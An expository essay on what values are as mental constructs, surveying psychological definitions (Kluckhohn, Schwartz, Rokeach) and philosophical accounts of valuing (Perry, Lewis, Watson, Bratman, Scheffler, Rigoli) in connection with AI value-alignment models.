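# Values as mental constructs that guide preferences: the philosophical and psychological background

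## What it means to call a value a mental construct

In psychology, a value is a general standard, such as fairness or security, by which a person judges actions and states of affairs. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, traces the philosophical use of the word to Hermann Lotze in the nineteenth century and the first psychological theory of values to Philip Vernon and Gordon Allport in 1931. Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted the idea much later, when they began to ask how a program could act in line with what people care about. Among them, Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, describe values as mental constructs that agents use to decide which state of the world they prefer. They write that the values an agent ranks highest determine this preference, and that an agent's belief system very rarely consists of a single value.

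Montes and Sierra don't argue for either claim. They borrowed both as a starting point for a computer model. For the first they cite Miceli and Castelfranchi's *A cognitive approach to values* (1989), which analyses a value as a kind of evaluative belief. For the second they cite a 2012 overview by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz of his theory of basic values. Schwartz does hold that view. In another overview, *Basic Human Values*, he writes that everyone has numerous values and that their importance varies from person to person. Whether the two claims are true depends on that older literature, and first on what its writers meant by "value".

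### Values, worth and numbers

Steinert notes that most psychologists now distinguish "value" in the singular, a quality of an object, from "values" in the plural, the principles or ideals that people consider important. A wedding ring's worth to its owner is value in the first sense. Sociologists did not always make this distinction. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society records Howard Becker's 1950 definition of a value as "any object of any need", which would include a loaf of bread.

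Economists and computer scientists also use "value" to mean a number. The value of a good may be the sum a buyer would pay for it. In reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward, the value of a state is the total reward the program can expect from that state onward. A program can have such a number for every position in a board game without having any general standard. Montes and Sierra slightly blur the distinction between numbers and standards when they write that values can serve as "numerical quantifiers" of how desirable a state is. Their model assigns numbers to preferences rather than to values themselves. For example, it measures how much an agent prefers one state to another when judging only by equality.

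### A Sunday morning

The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn (1951), in *Values and Value-Orientations*, describes a man who goes to church on Sunday although, his values aside, he would much rather start his golf game early. This example illustrates the remaining terms. The man is an agent, meaning anything that chooses between actions, so a program or a committee could be one too. The morning could turn out in two ways, called states. These differ in the features that matter to him, namely whether he has sat with the congregation and whether he has played golf. His preference is his ranking of one state above the other.

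Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, also uses churchgoing as an example. He suggests that, for a given person, it might promote tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism (pleasure, treated as a value), self-direction and stimulation. The morning in church would therefore rank higher if the man considered only tradition, and golf would if he considered only pleasure. His choice depends on his value priorities, the relative importance he gives to each value. Either choice is a trade-off, since he accepts less by one value to get more by another. His neighbour may have exactly the same values in a different order and choose golf. Schwartz adds that a value must be relevant to the action as well as important, because relevance makes the value more likely to come to mind.

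### Four definitions

Kluckhohn defined a value as a conception "of the desirable", explicit or implicit, that influences an individual's or group's choice of ends, means and manner of action. "Desirable" here means what people think it proper to want, which excludes the many things they want but blame themselves for wanting.

In *Field Theory in Social Science* (1951), the psychologist Kurt Lewin described motivation in terms of forces that pull a person toward some activities and push them away from others. A goal exerts such a force, whereas a value affects which activities attract or repel. A person who values fairness, for example, does not try to "reach" it. Lewin therefore classed values with power, which is only the possibility of exerting pressure. A manager has power over a clerk even while leaving the clerk alone. Similarly, a person can value fairness without it having any effect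 until a relevant situation arises, such as dividing a bill.

Milton Rokeach's 1973 definition, which Steinert quotes, describes a value as an enduring belief that some way of acting, or some end-state of existence, is personally or socially preferable to its opposite. Schwartz also defined a value as a belief about desirable end states or modes of conduct, one that applies across situations and guides how people choose and judge. He added that a person's values are ranked by importance. He published this definition in 1992 and restated it in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994).

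Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, compared ten definitions, including these four, and found wide agreement that values guide behaviour and concern what is desirable or important in actions or outcomes. Several of the theorists also allow that groups can have values. The theorists disagree on what sort of thing a value is, variously calling it a conception, a belief, a principle or a conviction. Osman and d'Inverno do not choose among these, because their computer model works the same way whichever is right.

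Lewin and Schwartz contradict each other, at least in their wording, on whether values are goals. Lewin denied that a value has the character of a goal, while Schwartz called values "desirable transsituational goals" in a 1994 article. Much of the disagreement is over the word "goal". Lewin's goals belong to a particular situation and can be reached, whereas Schwartz's are never completed. Some disagreement remains, however. Schwartz's account suits security, which is a condition that people can have, lose and regain, but Lewin's suits fairness, which is largely about how people reach any condition.

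Montes and Sierra compare only states, which assumes that the worth of a value lies entirely in the outcomes of the actions it motivates. This makes it awkward for them to represent values that concern how people act. Kluckhohn insisted that people value ways of acting too, and pointed out that they often agree on an objective but quarrel violently over the means. Half of the 36 values on Rokeach's list are modes of conduct, such as politeness and courage. Schwartz, by contrast, finds "neither conceptual nor empirical support" in his survey proposal for treating modes of conduct as values in their own right. A modeller who wants to keep honesty can always add "someone has told a lie" to the description of a state. The description then covers past actions as well as the current condition of the world, and it is unclear how much of the past it can include before judging outcomes differs only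 in name from judging conduct.

Kluckhohn and Schwartz would also disagree about the golfer. Kluckhohn would call the wish to play an impulse that the man's values hold in check, while Schwartz would count pleasure as a value too and say that the man's values conflict. (Kluckhohn would also count pleasure as a value if the golfer thought it right to take his pleasure and could say why.) How many values a person has therefore depends partly on how strict a definition one uses. Schwartz defines values as ranked against one another, so his definition assumes that a person has more than one, and the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

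### Likings, needs, attitudes, norms, traits and goals

Smith eats spinach rather than broccoli. Kluckhohn calls this a mere preference if Smith simply likes spinach better, but by definition one of his values if he defends the choice by citing its vitamins and minerals. This seems too generous, since Smith surely values his health rather than the spinach, but the test is a good one because a value comes with a justification. Although Smith ranks spinach above broccoli in both cases, a value explains his ranking only in the second.

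Schwartz contrasts thirst, which is a need, with security and independence, which are values. The difference is that an animal can be thirsty without any idea of what is worth wanting. Values can still arise from needs. *Values Theory and Research* quotes Grube and colleagues, who in 1994 described values as "cognitive representations" of individual needs and desires and of society's demands. Schwartz explains that such representations arise because people have to put their requirements into words to coordinate with one another. A need for safety becomes the value of security when people can name it, argue about it and ask others to respect it.

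An attitude has a particular object. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people said whether they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, and each answer expressed an attitude to that one question. Schwartz found that people who gave more weight to tradition and conformity were less inclined to agree, while those who gave more weight to universalism (tolerance and concern for all people) were more inclined to. Tradition and universalism also bear on questions about school, work or immigration, to which this attitude doesn't apply.

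For Kluckhohn, a standard becomes a value only when someone internalises it. Norms are imposed from outside. Another of Kluckhohn's examples is the rule against driving through Harvard Square at sixty-five miles an hour, which the police will enforce even on a driver who thinks it idiotic. A driwho slows down out of concern for pedestrians, even where there are no police, is acting on a value. Montes and Sierra likewise treat norms as constraints that a designer imposes on agents and that the agents cannot change.

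Traits describe what people are like, and values describe what they find important, so a timid man may prize courage above everything. People also talk about the two differently. Steinert observes that people use their traits to explain their conduct but seldom to justify it. "I am timid" explains a man's silence at a meeting without excusing it. Values also differ from goals, which in Lewin's sense can be completed. Helping a friend move house on Saturday is a goal that is over by the evening, but the loyalty behind it continues.

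### Inferring what nobody can see

Psychologists use the word "construct" for something they cannot observe directly and infer from what people say and do. Kluckhohn compared values to heat. A thermometer may show ninety degrees, but that reading is a manifestation of the heat, not the heat itself. In the same way, the sentence "people ought to help each other" is one manifestation of a value. Geert Hofstede, the Dutch psychologist of culture, also held that observers must infer values from behaviour and preferences.

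"Mental construct" can mean either a concept in the agent's mind or a concept in the theory of the scientist who studies the agent. Kluckhohn leaned toward the second meaning. He classed values as scientific abstractions, though he granted that they are in some sense "built into" the nervous systems of the people who have them. Montes and Sierra need the first meaning, because an observer's summary of someone's past choices does not help that person make the next one. The first is also much harder to establish, since a consistent pattern in someone's behavior may have many causes. The term is even harder to apply to groups. *Values* (2015) treats values as cognitive structures that researchers can study in groups as well as in individuals, but according to Steinert, Schwartz regards a culture's value orientation as a latent feature of the society that is not located in anyone's mind, in which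 case it is "mental" only figuratively.

Kluckhohn identified three kinds of evidence that someone has a value. The first is approval and disapproval, whether stated outright or shown through gossip, ridicule, guilt and acts of atonement. The second is effort. In his example, Brown works hardest for a scholarship in engineering, and Smith for a chance to act in a summer theatre. The third is choice among open alternatives. If three graduates of equal means and ability, all bound for business, can each have a new car, a year of travel or a year of further study from their fathers, their choices are evidence of what they value. So are the responses of five communities in the American Southwest to the same severe drought, when two turn mainly to technology, two turn mainly to ceremony, and one accepts it passively.

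Effort and choice alone do not show that someone holds a value. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed to measure how much an organism values something by the most work it will do to get it, but by that measure even a hungry rat has values. Kluckhohn replied that striving counts only where the observer can connect it with some conception of the desirable. He also required that the observer be able to put the supposed value into words that the person can understand and then accept or reject. This requirement gives weight to what people say, and Kluckhohn thought it was a mistake to assume that deeds are more honest than words. People, he wrote, "often lie by their acts and tell the truth with words". For example, a man who lies under unusual stress may still believe in telling the truth.

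A single opinion is poor evidence of a person's values. Schwartz notes that someone who picks freedom of speech as the most important aim for the country is probably tolerant, but could also be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government. Answers also depend on circumstances. Schwartz cites work by Clarke and colleagues on a four-item survey that sorts people into materialists, who put economic and physical security first, and post-materialists, who favour self-expression and quality of life. When the researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people in each class changed substantially. The jobs item yielded more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item yielded more when inflation was high. The answers evidently followed the economy, whereas a value is supposed to hold across situations. Inferring a value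 therefore requires consistent answers or choices from several parts of a person's life.

Inferring values from behavior risks circular reasoning. An observer who infers a love of learning from a graduate's year of study, and then explains the year of study by the love of learning, has explained nothing. Kluckhohn argued that only controlled tests can rigorously validate a model of someone's values, by showing how much it helps predict what the person does. He also asked for experiments on the supposed order of the values, since an observer may identify the right values but rank them wrongly.

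## Which kind of mental state a value is

Philosophers usually approach this question by asking what it is to value something, such as a friend, an opera or a standard like fairness. Their answers bear on values, in the sense of general standards, because to have fairness as a value is to value fairness. The main candidates are a desire, a desire about one's own desires, a judgement, a policy for making decisions, and a pattern of belief, emotion and motivation. Three examples of people show how these accounts differ.

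An addict can crave a drug and wish he didn't. According to *Addiction between compulsion and choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014), such a craving persists even when he knows he will lose his family, friends and job because of it. He can crave the drug without enjoying it or expecting to. Fear of withdrawal doesn't explain the craving either, since alcoholics and heroin addicts often relapse long after withdrawal is over.

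Another case is a depressed man who still believes that friendship is good but doesn't feel drawn to his friends and doesn't answer their messages. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), a symposium of three papers, includes Michael Stocker's description of people like him. They see all the good within reach but lack the will or strength to pursue it, and they need not think there is less of it than before.

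The last is a woman who says status means nothing to her. Yet she always takes the job with the grander title, feels hurt when colleagues leave the title off, and sees nothing odd in feeling hurt.

Before hearing any theory, most people would probably say that the addict does not value the drug and that the depressed man values friendship. They are likely to disagree about the woman.

### Desires, and desires about desires

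Ralph Barton Perry gave the simplest answer in his *General Theory of Value* (1926). He held that anything has value if someone takes an interest in it. By interest he meant any attitude for or against a thing, including liking and disliking, desire and aversion, seeking and avoiding. Perry was defining worth rather than the standards people hold, but his idea extends easily to standards. On this view, to have fairness as a value is just to want fairness. This explains why values move people, since a want is a motive. It also makes the woman's case easy, because she seeks status and therefore values it, whatever she says.

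The addict is the obvious difficulty for the view that valuing something is desiring it. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, quotes Perry as an opponent and argues that desiring and valuing can differ in two ways. A person may desire something more strongly than they value it, or may desire it without valuing it at all. Watson imagines a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player places no value on doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson also contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One chooses celibacy as the more fulfilling life and admits that he is giving up something good. The other thinks that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and so believes that he loses nothing.

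A follower of Perry could reply that the squash player's urge is an interest like any other, but that his larger interests defeat it. That predicts his behaviour correctly but misdescribes how he sees the matter. Another reply is that cravings aren't desires. Philosophy News' *Reconciling and Manifest and Scientific Images of Addiction* argues along these lines that long-term drug use leaves a standing motivation that drug-related cues trigger directly, so philosophers who treat addiction as a matter of desire need to reconsider. This could defend a theory about desire in some narrower sense, but it doesn't defend Perry's, because he counted seeking as an interest, and the addict certainly seeks the drug.

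Perry's account also seems to be wrong about the depressed man, who no longer seeks his friends' company. A defender can say the man would seek it if the depression lifted. But then his value consists in a desire he would have under better conditions, which is a different theory.

David Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who desires his high but does not desire to desire it therefore does not value it. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his paper for the 1989 symposium, defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He wanted a conceptual connection between value and motivation, which a desire about desires provides. He also chose not to define valuing as a belief that something is valuable because, as Kubala (2017) reports in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, that definition is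 circular unless someone first explains what believing a thing valuable consists in.

The depressed man may also pass Lewis's test, since he may badly want to want his friends' company, but he may no longer pass if the depression weakens that wish too. The woman probably fails, because she does not want to care about status and, if asked, would probably say she would rather not.

Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 used desires about desires to explain free will, gave an example that poses a problem for Lewis. A man wants to desire heroin because he is curious about what addiction is like, but he does not want to take any. It would be strange to say that he values heroin. Lewis's defenders can exclude him by counting only people who want the desire for the sake of its object, and not as an interesting experience. That seems a fair amendment, but "for the sake of its object" comes close to meaning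 "because they value it", which would make the account circular.

Watson objected more generally that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so adding one to an inner conflict increases the number of contenders without giving any of them authority. The addict may want to be rid of his craving and not care whether that wish wins. Frankfurt had anticipated this objection and replied that a person can end the series of higher-level desires by committing himself decisively to one of his desires, after which no question about higher levels remains. Watson thought this reply was either arbitrary or an admission that a desire gets its authority from commitment rather than from its level. He added that people deciding what to do normally start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not by inspecting their desires, and often come to value something they had not wanted before.

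### Judging something good

Watson's account draws on Plato, who held that reason judges what is good and that this judgement is itself a source of motivation. David Hume, by contrast, limited reason to working out how to get what a person wants. Following Plato, Watson describes two systems in each person. The valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with factual beliefs, produces judgements about what to do, all things considered. The motivational system is the set of considerations that actually move the person. An agent is free to the extent that the two systems coincide. Watson remarks that they would coincide completely in God, and that animals have only a motivational system.

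On Watson's account, a person's values are the principles and ends that he would put forward "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as defining a good and defensible life. The addict would not put forward the drug, so it is not among his values, however hard he pursues it. However, according to a comment by Stephen Kershnar on University at Buffalo's *Savulescu and Foddy*, a page for discussing their paper on addiction, Savulescu and Foddy hold that we do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying the desire. An addict who disowns his craving may only be telling others what they want to hear. Watson's definition allows for this by excluding self-deception, but it gives no test for it. He also warns that a desire can influence a person's judgement while it lasts, so that the drug seems worthwhile only during the craving.

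For Watson, some moral-sounding motives do not express values. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may still recoil from it, and feel guilty, after concluding that there is no reason to stay married. Watson classes this aversion with hunger and anger, because it persists independently of the person's judgement. He would presumably treat the woman's concern for status the same way, unless her denial is self-deception. According to Oxford University Press' *Gary Watson*, a set of study questions, some philosophers worry that his account demands too much of children and people with Alzheimer's disease, whose capacity to evaluate is limited. For example, a child may object strongly to being treated unfairly without being able to describe a good life.

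The depressed man presents the opposite problem, since he has the judgement but not the motive. In 1975 Watson held that to value something is partly to want it, and that if a supposed evaluation never inclined someone to act, this would be evidence that he did not hold it. Kubala notes that Watson had withdrawn this view by 1987, when he thought he had confused valuing with judging good, which "has no invariable connection with motivation". Kubala also cites Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example of someone who judges the Icelandic sagas valuable without being emotionally invested in them. Nothing need be wrong with such a reader, because a person can judge any number of things valuable but has the time and feeling to value only a few.

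Smith defends the connection by looking at deliberation. People judge options desirable in order to decide what to do. If someone could coherently think "yes, this is desirable, but so what?", deliberation would never lead to action. Adding a desire to do whatever is desirable would not help, because that desire would also have to connect with deliberation. It would presumably do so through a judgement that it is desirable to do what is desirable, and the same question would arise about that judgement. Smith concludes that a judgement of value and a motive have a necessary connection that can nevertheless fail. Someone who judges an act desirable either has some motive to do it or is, to that extent, irrational.

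The depressed man is then no counterexample, because he is irrational in this sense. Stocker rejected that description, arguing that despair and apathy are not always irrational. Smith replies that the only question is whether they are irrational when they stop a judgement from motivating someone, and points out that they also stop people from drawing inferences they have every reason to draw. His answer is reasonable, and it shows that the man's mind is not working as it should. But it leaves open whether the man, who has not replied to his friend, values the friendship now or only would if he were well.

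In 1992 Smith wrote that "valuing is believing valuable", and his book *The Moral Problem* (1994) explained this belief in a way that avoids Lewis's circle. To believe that an act is valuable is, roughly, to believe that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational. The depressed man can believe this about answering his friends, and the addict can believe that, if fully rational, he would not want himself to take the drug. The woman does not believe that she would want herself to pursue status if she were fully rational, so she does not value it on Smith's account or on Watson's.

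### Policies for deciding

Many people judge more things good than they can pursue. A graduate may think equally well of a life in medicine and a life in music, and those judgements don't settle which should govern her plans. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that commitment has to settle it. He holds that one central form of valuing is having a policy about what to count as a reason when deciding, and how much weight to give it. A woman with such a policy about music treats a rehearsal as a reason to turn down extra shifts, while another who admires music just as much but has no such policy does not. Sensible people can have different policies, and people can revise them.

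Policies also help with temptation. A diner may generally think it better to have one glass of wine than two, but prefer two for a few minutes in the middle of dinner. Both rankings are his, but his policy of stopping at one glass connects his decisions over many evenings, which gives the ranking he generally holds a better claim to represent his own view.

The addict has no policy of treating his craving as a reason, and may have a policy of ignoring it. The depressed man can keep his policy of counting each unanswered message as a reason to reply, and know that he is failing to act on it, much as people keep other intentions that they are too tired to carry out. Such a policy explains why the failure is his own better than a bare judgement does.

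Bratman's supporters have to decide whether a policy can be tacit. If it can, the woman has one about status, because titles count when she compares jobs. Otherwise she has none, because she would not acknowledge one. But the addict also gives the drug weight when he plans his day, so a tacit policy must involve more than giving something weight in practice. Unlike the addict, though, the woman may have no wish to reason differently.

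Another objection is that it is unclear why an earlier decision to care about music should give someone a reason to keep caring about it. A driver who seriously reconsiders which road to take would not count his earlier choice as a reason. Bratman answers that policies unify a person's life over time, so someone who constantly dropped them would lose the ability to govern that life. This is a good reason to have stable policies, but not obviously a reason to keep any particular one.

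### Patterns of belief, feeling and action

In the opening essay of *Equality and Tradition*, Samuel Scheffler treats valuing as a syndrome with several parts rather than a single state. Kubala lists four conditions for valuing something for its own sake. The person believes that the thing is good or worthy, is open to a range of emotions about it, is disposed to experience those emotions as appropriate, and is disposed to treat considerations about it as reasons for acting. For example, an opera lover thinks opera is worthwhile, feels disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance, finds that disappointment appropriate, and lets opera influence her plans.

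The addict has strong feelings about his drug and acts on them, but he does not value it, because he neither believes it is good nor finds his craving fitting. The depressed man believes that friendship is good but does not fully meet any of Scheffler's other conditions for valuing it. Scheffler's supporters can say that the depressed man still has the dispositions and that depression prevents them from showing, as packing prevents a fragile glass from breaking. Whether that is true of a particular man depends on how long his depression lasts and what he does when it lifts.

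Tiberius, in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, gives a looser account that fits the depressed man better. To value something is to have a coordinated pattern of emotions and motivations toward it, and to take it to be relevant to how one's life goes. Someone who values being a parent plans time with her child, enjoys it, minds missing the ballet recital, and considers how she is doing as a parent when she takes stock of her life. Tiberius allows that a value may not be fully realised because these elements don't all align. The depressed man would therefore value friendship, but incompletely.

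This leaves open how to describe a person whose judgement and feelings conflict permanently. A reviewer of her later book, *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, suggests in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that such a conflict need not show ambivalence. The person may really value what he judges valuable even though his feelings don't follow, like an ascetic who controls his unruly feelings by willpower. If so, the judgement has a special place in the pattern after all.

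Kubala uses the example of Rafael, who believes that professional sport is worthless, to argue the opposite. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, Rafael starts watching matches in pubs and learning about the German players. He is disappointed when Germany loses the final, and he thinks his disappointment is fitting. When asked whether following football is a worthy pursuit, he still says no. Rafael meets all of Scheffler's conditions except the belief that football is valuable, and Kubala holds that he values it anyway.

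One reply is that Rafael values the excitement of the tournament, which he does think good. Kubala proposes to test this by seeing whether he keeps watching football when the tournament is over. Another reply is that he must believe, without realising it, that football is valuable. But the only evidence for this hidden belief would be his feelings and behaviour, so they would still come first in explaining why anyone credits him with the value. The argument seems right about football, which Rafael doesn't demand that anyone else watch. It is less clearly right about standards such as fairness, which people use to judge others as well as to guide their own choices.

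The woman who denies caring about status finds her own reactions fitting, as Rafael does. Watson's reluctant spouse feels guilty about divorce but thinks the guilt is groundless. This difference gives a principled reason to count status among the woman's values and to exclude the horror of divorce from the spouse's. Neither desire nor judgement alone provides such a reason.

Rossi et al. reject all of these accounts, including those that combine several mental states. They hold that to value something is to have a sentiment toward it, and that there are as many ways of valuing as there are types of sentiment. This fits the fact that people value a friend and a constitution quite differently, but it makes it harder to say what people are doing when they compare the two.

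### An evaluation with its goal cut off

Miceli and Castelfranchi approached values as cognitive scientists, asking what type of mental object a value is before considering what it does in society. They begin with ordinary evaluation, which they define as assuming that something has the power to achieve a goal, as when a cook believes that a knife is good for slicing bread. An evaluation therefore has the form "x is good for g", where x is the thing evaluated and g is the goal. Consoli, in a lexicon entry on evaluation, defines a goal as a representation of the world that regulates an agent's behaviour so as to make the world match it.

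A value is an evaluation with no goal specified. Someone who calls altruism a value means that it is good, but does not say what it is good for, and may not know. Miceli and Castelfranchi call this a "cut off" evaluation. It is still a belief, and it still has the form of a belief about a means.

They use this to explain why values seem impossible to refute. The cook can test her opinion of the knife by slicing a loaf, but nobody can test whether altruism is good like this, because there is no stated goal it could fail to achieve. If altruism makes someone poor, a believer can answer that it was never supposed to make anyone rich.

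The missing goal also explains why values are vague. If a knife is for slicing bread, that purpose determines which of its features matter and how sharp it must be. Without a purpose, nothing determines how much altruism is enough, whether it extends to strangers, or whether it includes giving to a friend who will waste the money. This vagueness also makes values useful. Miceli and Castelfranchi say that values have high generality and "generative power", meaning that a person can use one value to evaluate many different things, including unfamiliar situations.

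Values feel binding for a related reason. Smith retells an example from Philippa Foot in which a man wants to go home and is told that he should catch the noon train. If he stops wanting to go home, the advice has to be taken back. Advice that mentions a goal doesn't apply to people who don't have that goal. "You should be altruistic" mentions no goal, so nobody can reject it by saying they lack the goal, and it appears to apply to everyone. Miceli and Castelfranchi accordingly place values close to norms, which are also absolute commands. Their later work, *The role of evaluation in cognition and social interaction* (2000), adds that values are terminal. This also fits the theory, since a chain of questions about what things are good for has to stop where no further goal is available.

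Foot's discussion also reveals a gap in this explanation. A rule of etiquette requires people to answer a letter in the third person if it was written in the third person, whether or not doing so serves any desire of theirs. Yet many people know the rule and feel no obligation to follow it. Holding a value involves embracing a standard, not merely recognising it. The fact that a standard doesn't depend on a goal can explain why people can't escape it by disowning a purpose, but not why they embrace it.

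People can also often say what their values are for, such as that honesty maintains trust or that security allows them to plan. Tenen notes that one can value the same thing both for its own sake and for the sake of other things, and Tiberius observes that people value some things largely as a means, such as running marathons for their health. Miceli and Castelfranchi's theory can accommodate some of these cases by counting only the end as a value. The belief that marathons are good for health is then an ordinary evaluation, and the value is the belief that health is simply good. Similarly, Kluckhohn's Smith, who defended spinach by citing its vitamins, would have an evaluation of spinach and a value of health.

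Honesty is harder, because the person has both the value and a purpose for it. Kubala's test can help here. We value a thing only as a means if we would give it up without a sense of loss once something else did the job. Suppose that a lie would preserve a friend's trust better than the truth, and nobody would ever find out. Someone who tells the lie without regret had evaluated honesty as a means to trust. Someone who refuses, or who lies and feels the loss, still knows the purpose he gave for honesty, but his belief that honesty is good does not depend on it. The theory therefore works better if "cut off" means that the value has become independent of any goal. This amends Miceli and Castelfranchi's definition, under which the person lacks information about the goal.

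Their theory mostly agrees with the judgement accounts on the three cases. The addict has the goal of getting the drug but does not evaluate the drug as good. The depressed man keeps his belief, which leaves the same problem of explaining why it no longer moves him. The woman can have the value only if people can hold evaluative beliefs that they would sincerely deny.

### How a means could become an end

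If a value is an evaluation that has lost its goal, *The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) proposes how the goal is lost. It describes a hierarchy with three levels. The bottom level contains experiences that people find good or bad by nature, such as food, pain, admiration and contempt. Rigoli calls these "basic values", though they are not standards. The middle level contains actions and outcomes that lead to such experiences in particular circumstances. The top level contains ultimate values, general rules or goals such as "do not lie" or "conquer land" that lead to good experiences across many circumstances. In this account, the brain selects an ultimate value because it is a good means to basic rewards. The person then pursues it as an end, unaware of where it came from.

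Animal experiments provide some support for the idea that means can become ends. After a token has been paired with food, an animal will learn actions that earn the token even if those actions never lead to food. But learning to work for a token is very different from coming to value honesty as an end, and Rigoli presents a theory rather than an experiment.

Rigoli illustrates the theory with Alexander the Great, who considers devoting himself to conquest, philosophy or luxury. Each aim prescribes an action in each of three settings, and each action has an invented probability of reward:

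| Setting | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | charge the enemy, 0.9 | flee, 0.2 | flee, 0.2 |
| Palace | motivate the nobles, 0.4 | talk to philosophers, 0.4 | drink, 0.6 |
| Agora (public square) | parade, 0.9 | talk to philosophers, 0.5 | court women, 0.3 |

On this theory, the brain takes reward as given and infers which aim would most probably have produced it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each aim is proportional to its initial appeal multiplied by the chance that pursuing it brings reward, averaged over the settings. If the settings are equally common, the chance of reward is 0.73 for conquest and 0.37 each for philosophy and luxury. If the aims also start with equal appeal, their final probabilities are 0.5 for conquest and 0.25 each for philosophy and luxury. Rigoli's Alexander ends up with 0.7 for conquest, 0.1 for philosophy and 0.2 for luxury.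 No mixture of the three settings could by itself make luxury twice as probable as philosophy, so he must have found the aims unequally appealing to begin with.

Alexander therefore chooses conquest, and pursues it even in the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding. Rigoli thinks people evolved to accept such losses because a general rule simplifies choice. For example, someone who never lies does not have to work out the consequences of each possible lie.

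Two further quantities help describe how vigorously people pursue their ultimate values and how they feel. One is uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the final probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one aim has all the probability and highest when all aims are equally probable. For Rigoli's Alexander it is 0.80 out of a possible 1.10, using natural logarithms. Rigoli suggests that people pursue a value more vigorously when they are less uncertain about it. The other quantity is the chance of reward given the chosen value, which is supposed to determine mood. A penitent who believes that life is for suffering may pursue that value vigorously, because he expects every alternative to be worse, and still be miserable.

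Rigoli tentatively interprets depression as extreme uncertainty about ultimate values, together with a chosen value that promises little reward. This would explain why the depressed man lacks energy, but it does not fit him exactly, because he doesn't doubt that friendship is good. To describe him, the theory would have to separate what he believes about friendship from the probability his brain assigns to it as a source of reward.

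To account for the addict, Rigoli adds the influence of cues. The sight of alcohol may overwhelm a man whose ultimate value is family life, because it brings to mind the setting in which drinking is rewarding. Rigoli reports that palace cues switch Alexander, in the example, from conquest to luxury, but the published numbers don't quite produce this result. With equal starting appeal and equally common settings, the palace cue lowers conquest from 0.50 to 0.39 and raises luxury from 0.25 to 0.34, so conquest still wins. A cue strong enough to make Alexander certain that he was in the palace would reverse the order. A more serious difficulty is that Holton and Berridge's addict may neither enjoy the drug nor expect to. Rigoli's cues work by raising the expected reward, so they explain the drinker who looks forward to his drink better than the one who does not.

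Rigoli's account can explain the woman who denies caring about status, because the inference it describes happens outside awareness. Years of other people's admiration could have made status her ultimate value without her ever forming an opinion about it.

Rigoli's model selects a single ultimate value at a time, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people usually act on several. Rigoli lists this as a limitation and suggests that all the available values might motivate behaviour in proportion to their probabilities. Conquest would then account for 70% of Alexander's motivation, pleasure for 20% and philosophy for 10%.

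### What would change a person's preference

For Montes and Sierra, a value only has to rank states, and all of these accounts allow that. The accounts differ on what would change the ranking. Suppose friendship is one of a man's values, and he can spend the evening visiting a friend or alone on his sofa.

If Perry is right, the man ranks the two evenings by how strongly each attracts him. Tiredness that makes the sofa more attractive also changes what he values, so he cannot stay at home against his values. If Lewis is right, the man's value influences his desires directly, and influences how he spends the evening only through those desires. We would expect him to try to become more sociable, perhaps by getting rid of the television, and his preferences to change slowly as a result.

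On the judgement accounts, if someone convinces him that the visit matters, he should come to prefer it even though he is just as tired, unless depression or something similar intervenes. Lewis named a precise version of this idea the Desire-as-Belief thesis. *Desire Expectation Invariance* defines it as the claim that a rational person desires something exactly to the degree that she believes it good. According to *Desire Beyond Belief*, Lewis examined the thesis using decision theory, which represents beliefs as probabilities and desires as numbers.

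Suppose there are four equally probable cases, according to whether the man will visit and whether visiting is good. The probability that visiting is good is 1/2, so on the thesis his desire to visit is also 1/2. He then learns that he will visit or that visiting is good, or both. Three cases remain and visiting is good in two of them, so his desire rises to 2/3. Next he learns that he will visit. Two cases remain and visiting is good in one of them, so his desire falls back to 1/2. But Lewis assumed that merely learning that something will happen cannot change how desirable it is, and on that assumption the thesis contradicts itself. *Desire Expectation Invariance* drops the assumption. The thesis still fails if things can only be good or not good, but a version in which desire follows the expected amount of goodness is consistent, provided that the content of statements about value is not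 fixed. The judgement accounts can therefore predict the strength of preferences as well as their direction, but not by equating desire with the probability of goodness.

Bratman's account implies that the man decided before the evening how much weight to give the friend. His preference should persist even if staying on the sofa seems more appealing at seven o'clock, but this policy may have no effect if he sits down from habit without deciding anything. According to Scheffler and Tiberius, belief, feeling and readiness to act should normally favour the same way of spending the evening. When they don't, his choice will be easier to predict from what he believes, how he feels about the friend and how he usually treats him than from his stated beliefs alone.

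Miceli and Castelfranchi's theory implies that the man can rank kinds of evening he has never experienced, because "friendship is good" applies to them too. It also implies that news about consequences will have little effect on his preference. If he reads that friends do nothing for his health, he should prefer the visit as much as before, whereas someone who saw friends only as a means to health would lose interest. Rigoli agrees that the preference will persist in the short run, but expects it to weaken if friendship stops bringing rewards across many different situations. Rigoli also expects the man to stay home for an evening if he has to walk past the sofa to reach the door.

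## Arguments over whether one value could be enough

None of these accounts settles how many values a person has. The man with the free evening might judge everything by friendship, or by friendship and a dozen other standards. The philosophers who have argued most about the number of values have usually asked how many things are good, not how many standards people hold. Monists hold that everything good is good for the same reason, for example because it gives pleasure. Pluralists hold that several things, such as pleasure, knowledge and justice, are good for separate reasons, and that none of these reduces to another or to something more basic. According to *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and G. E. Moore all assumed monism, openly or not, and pluralism became the dominant view only fairly recently.

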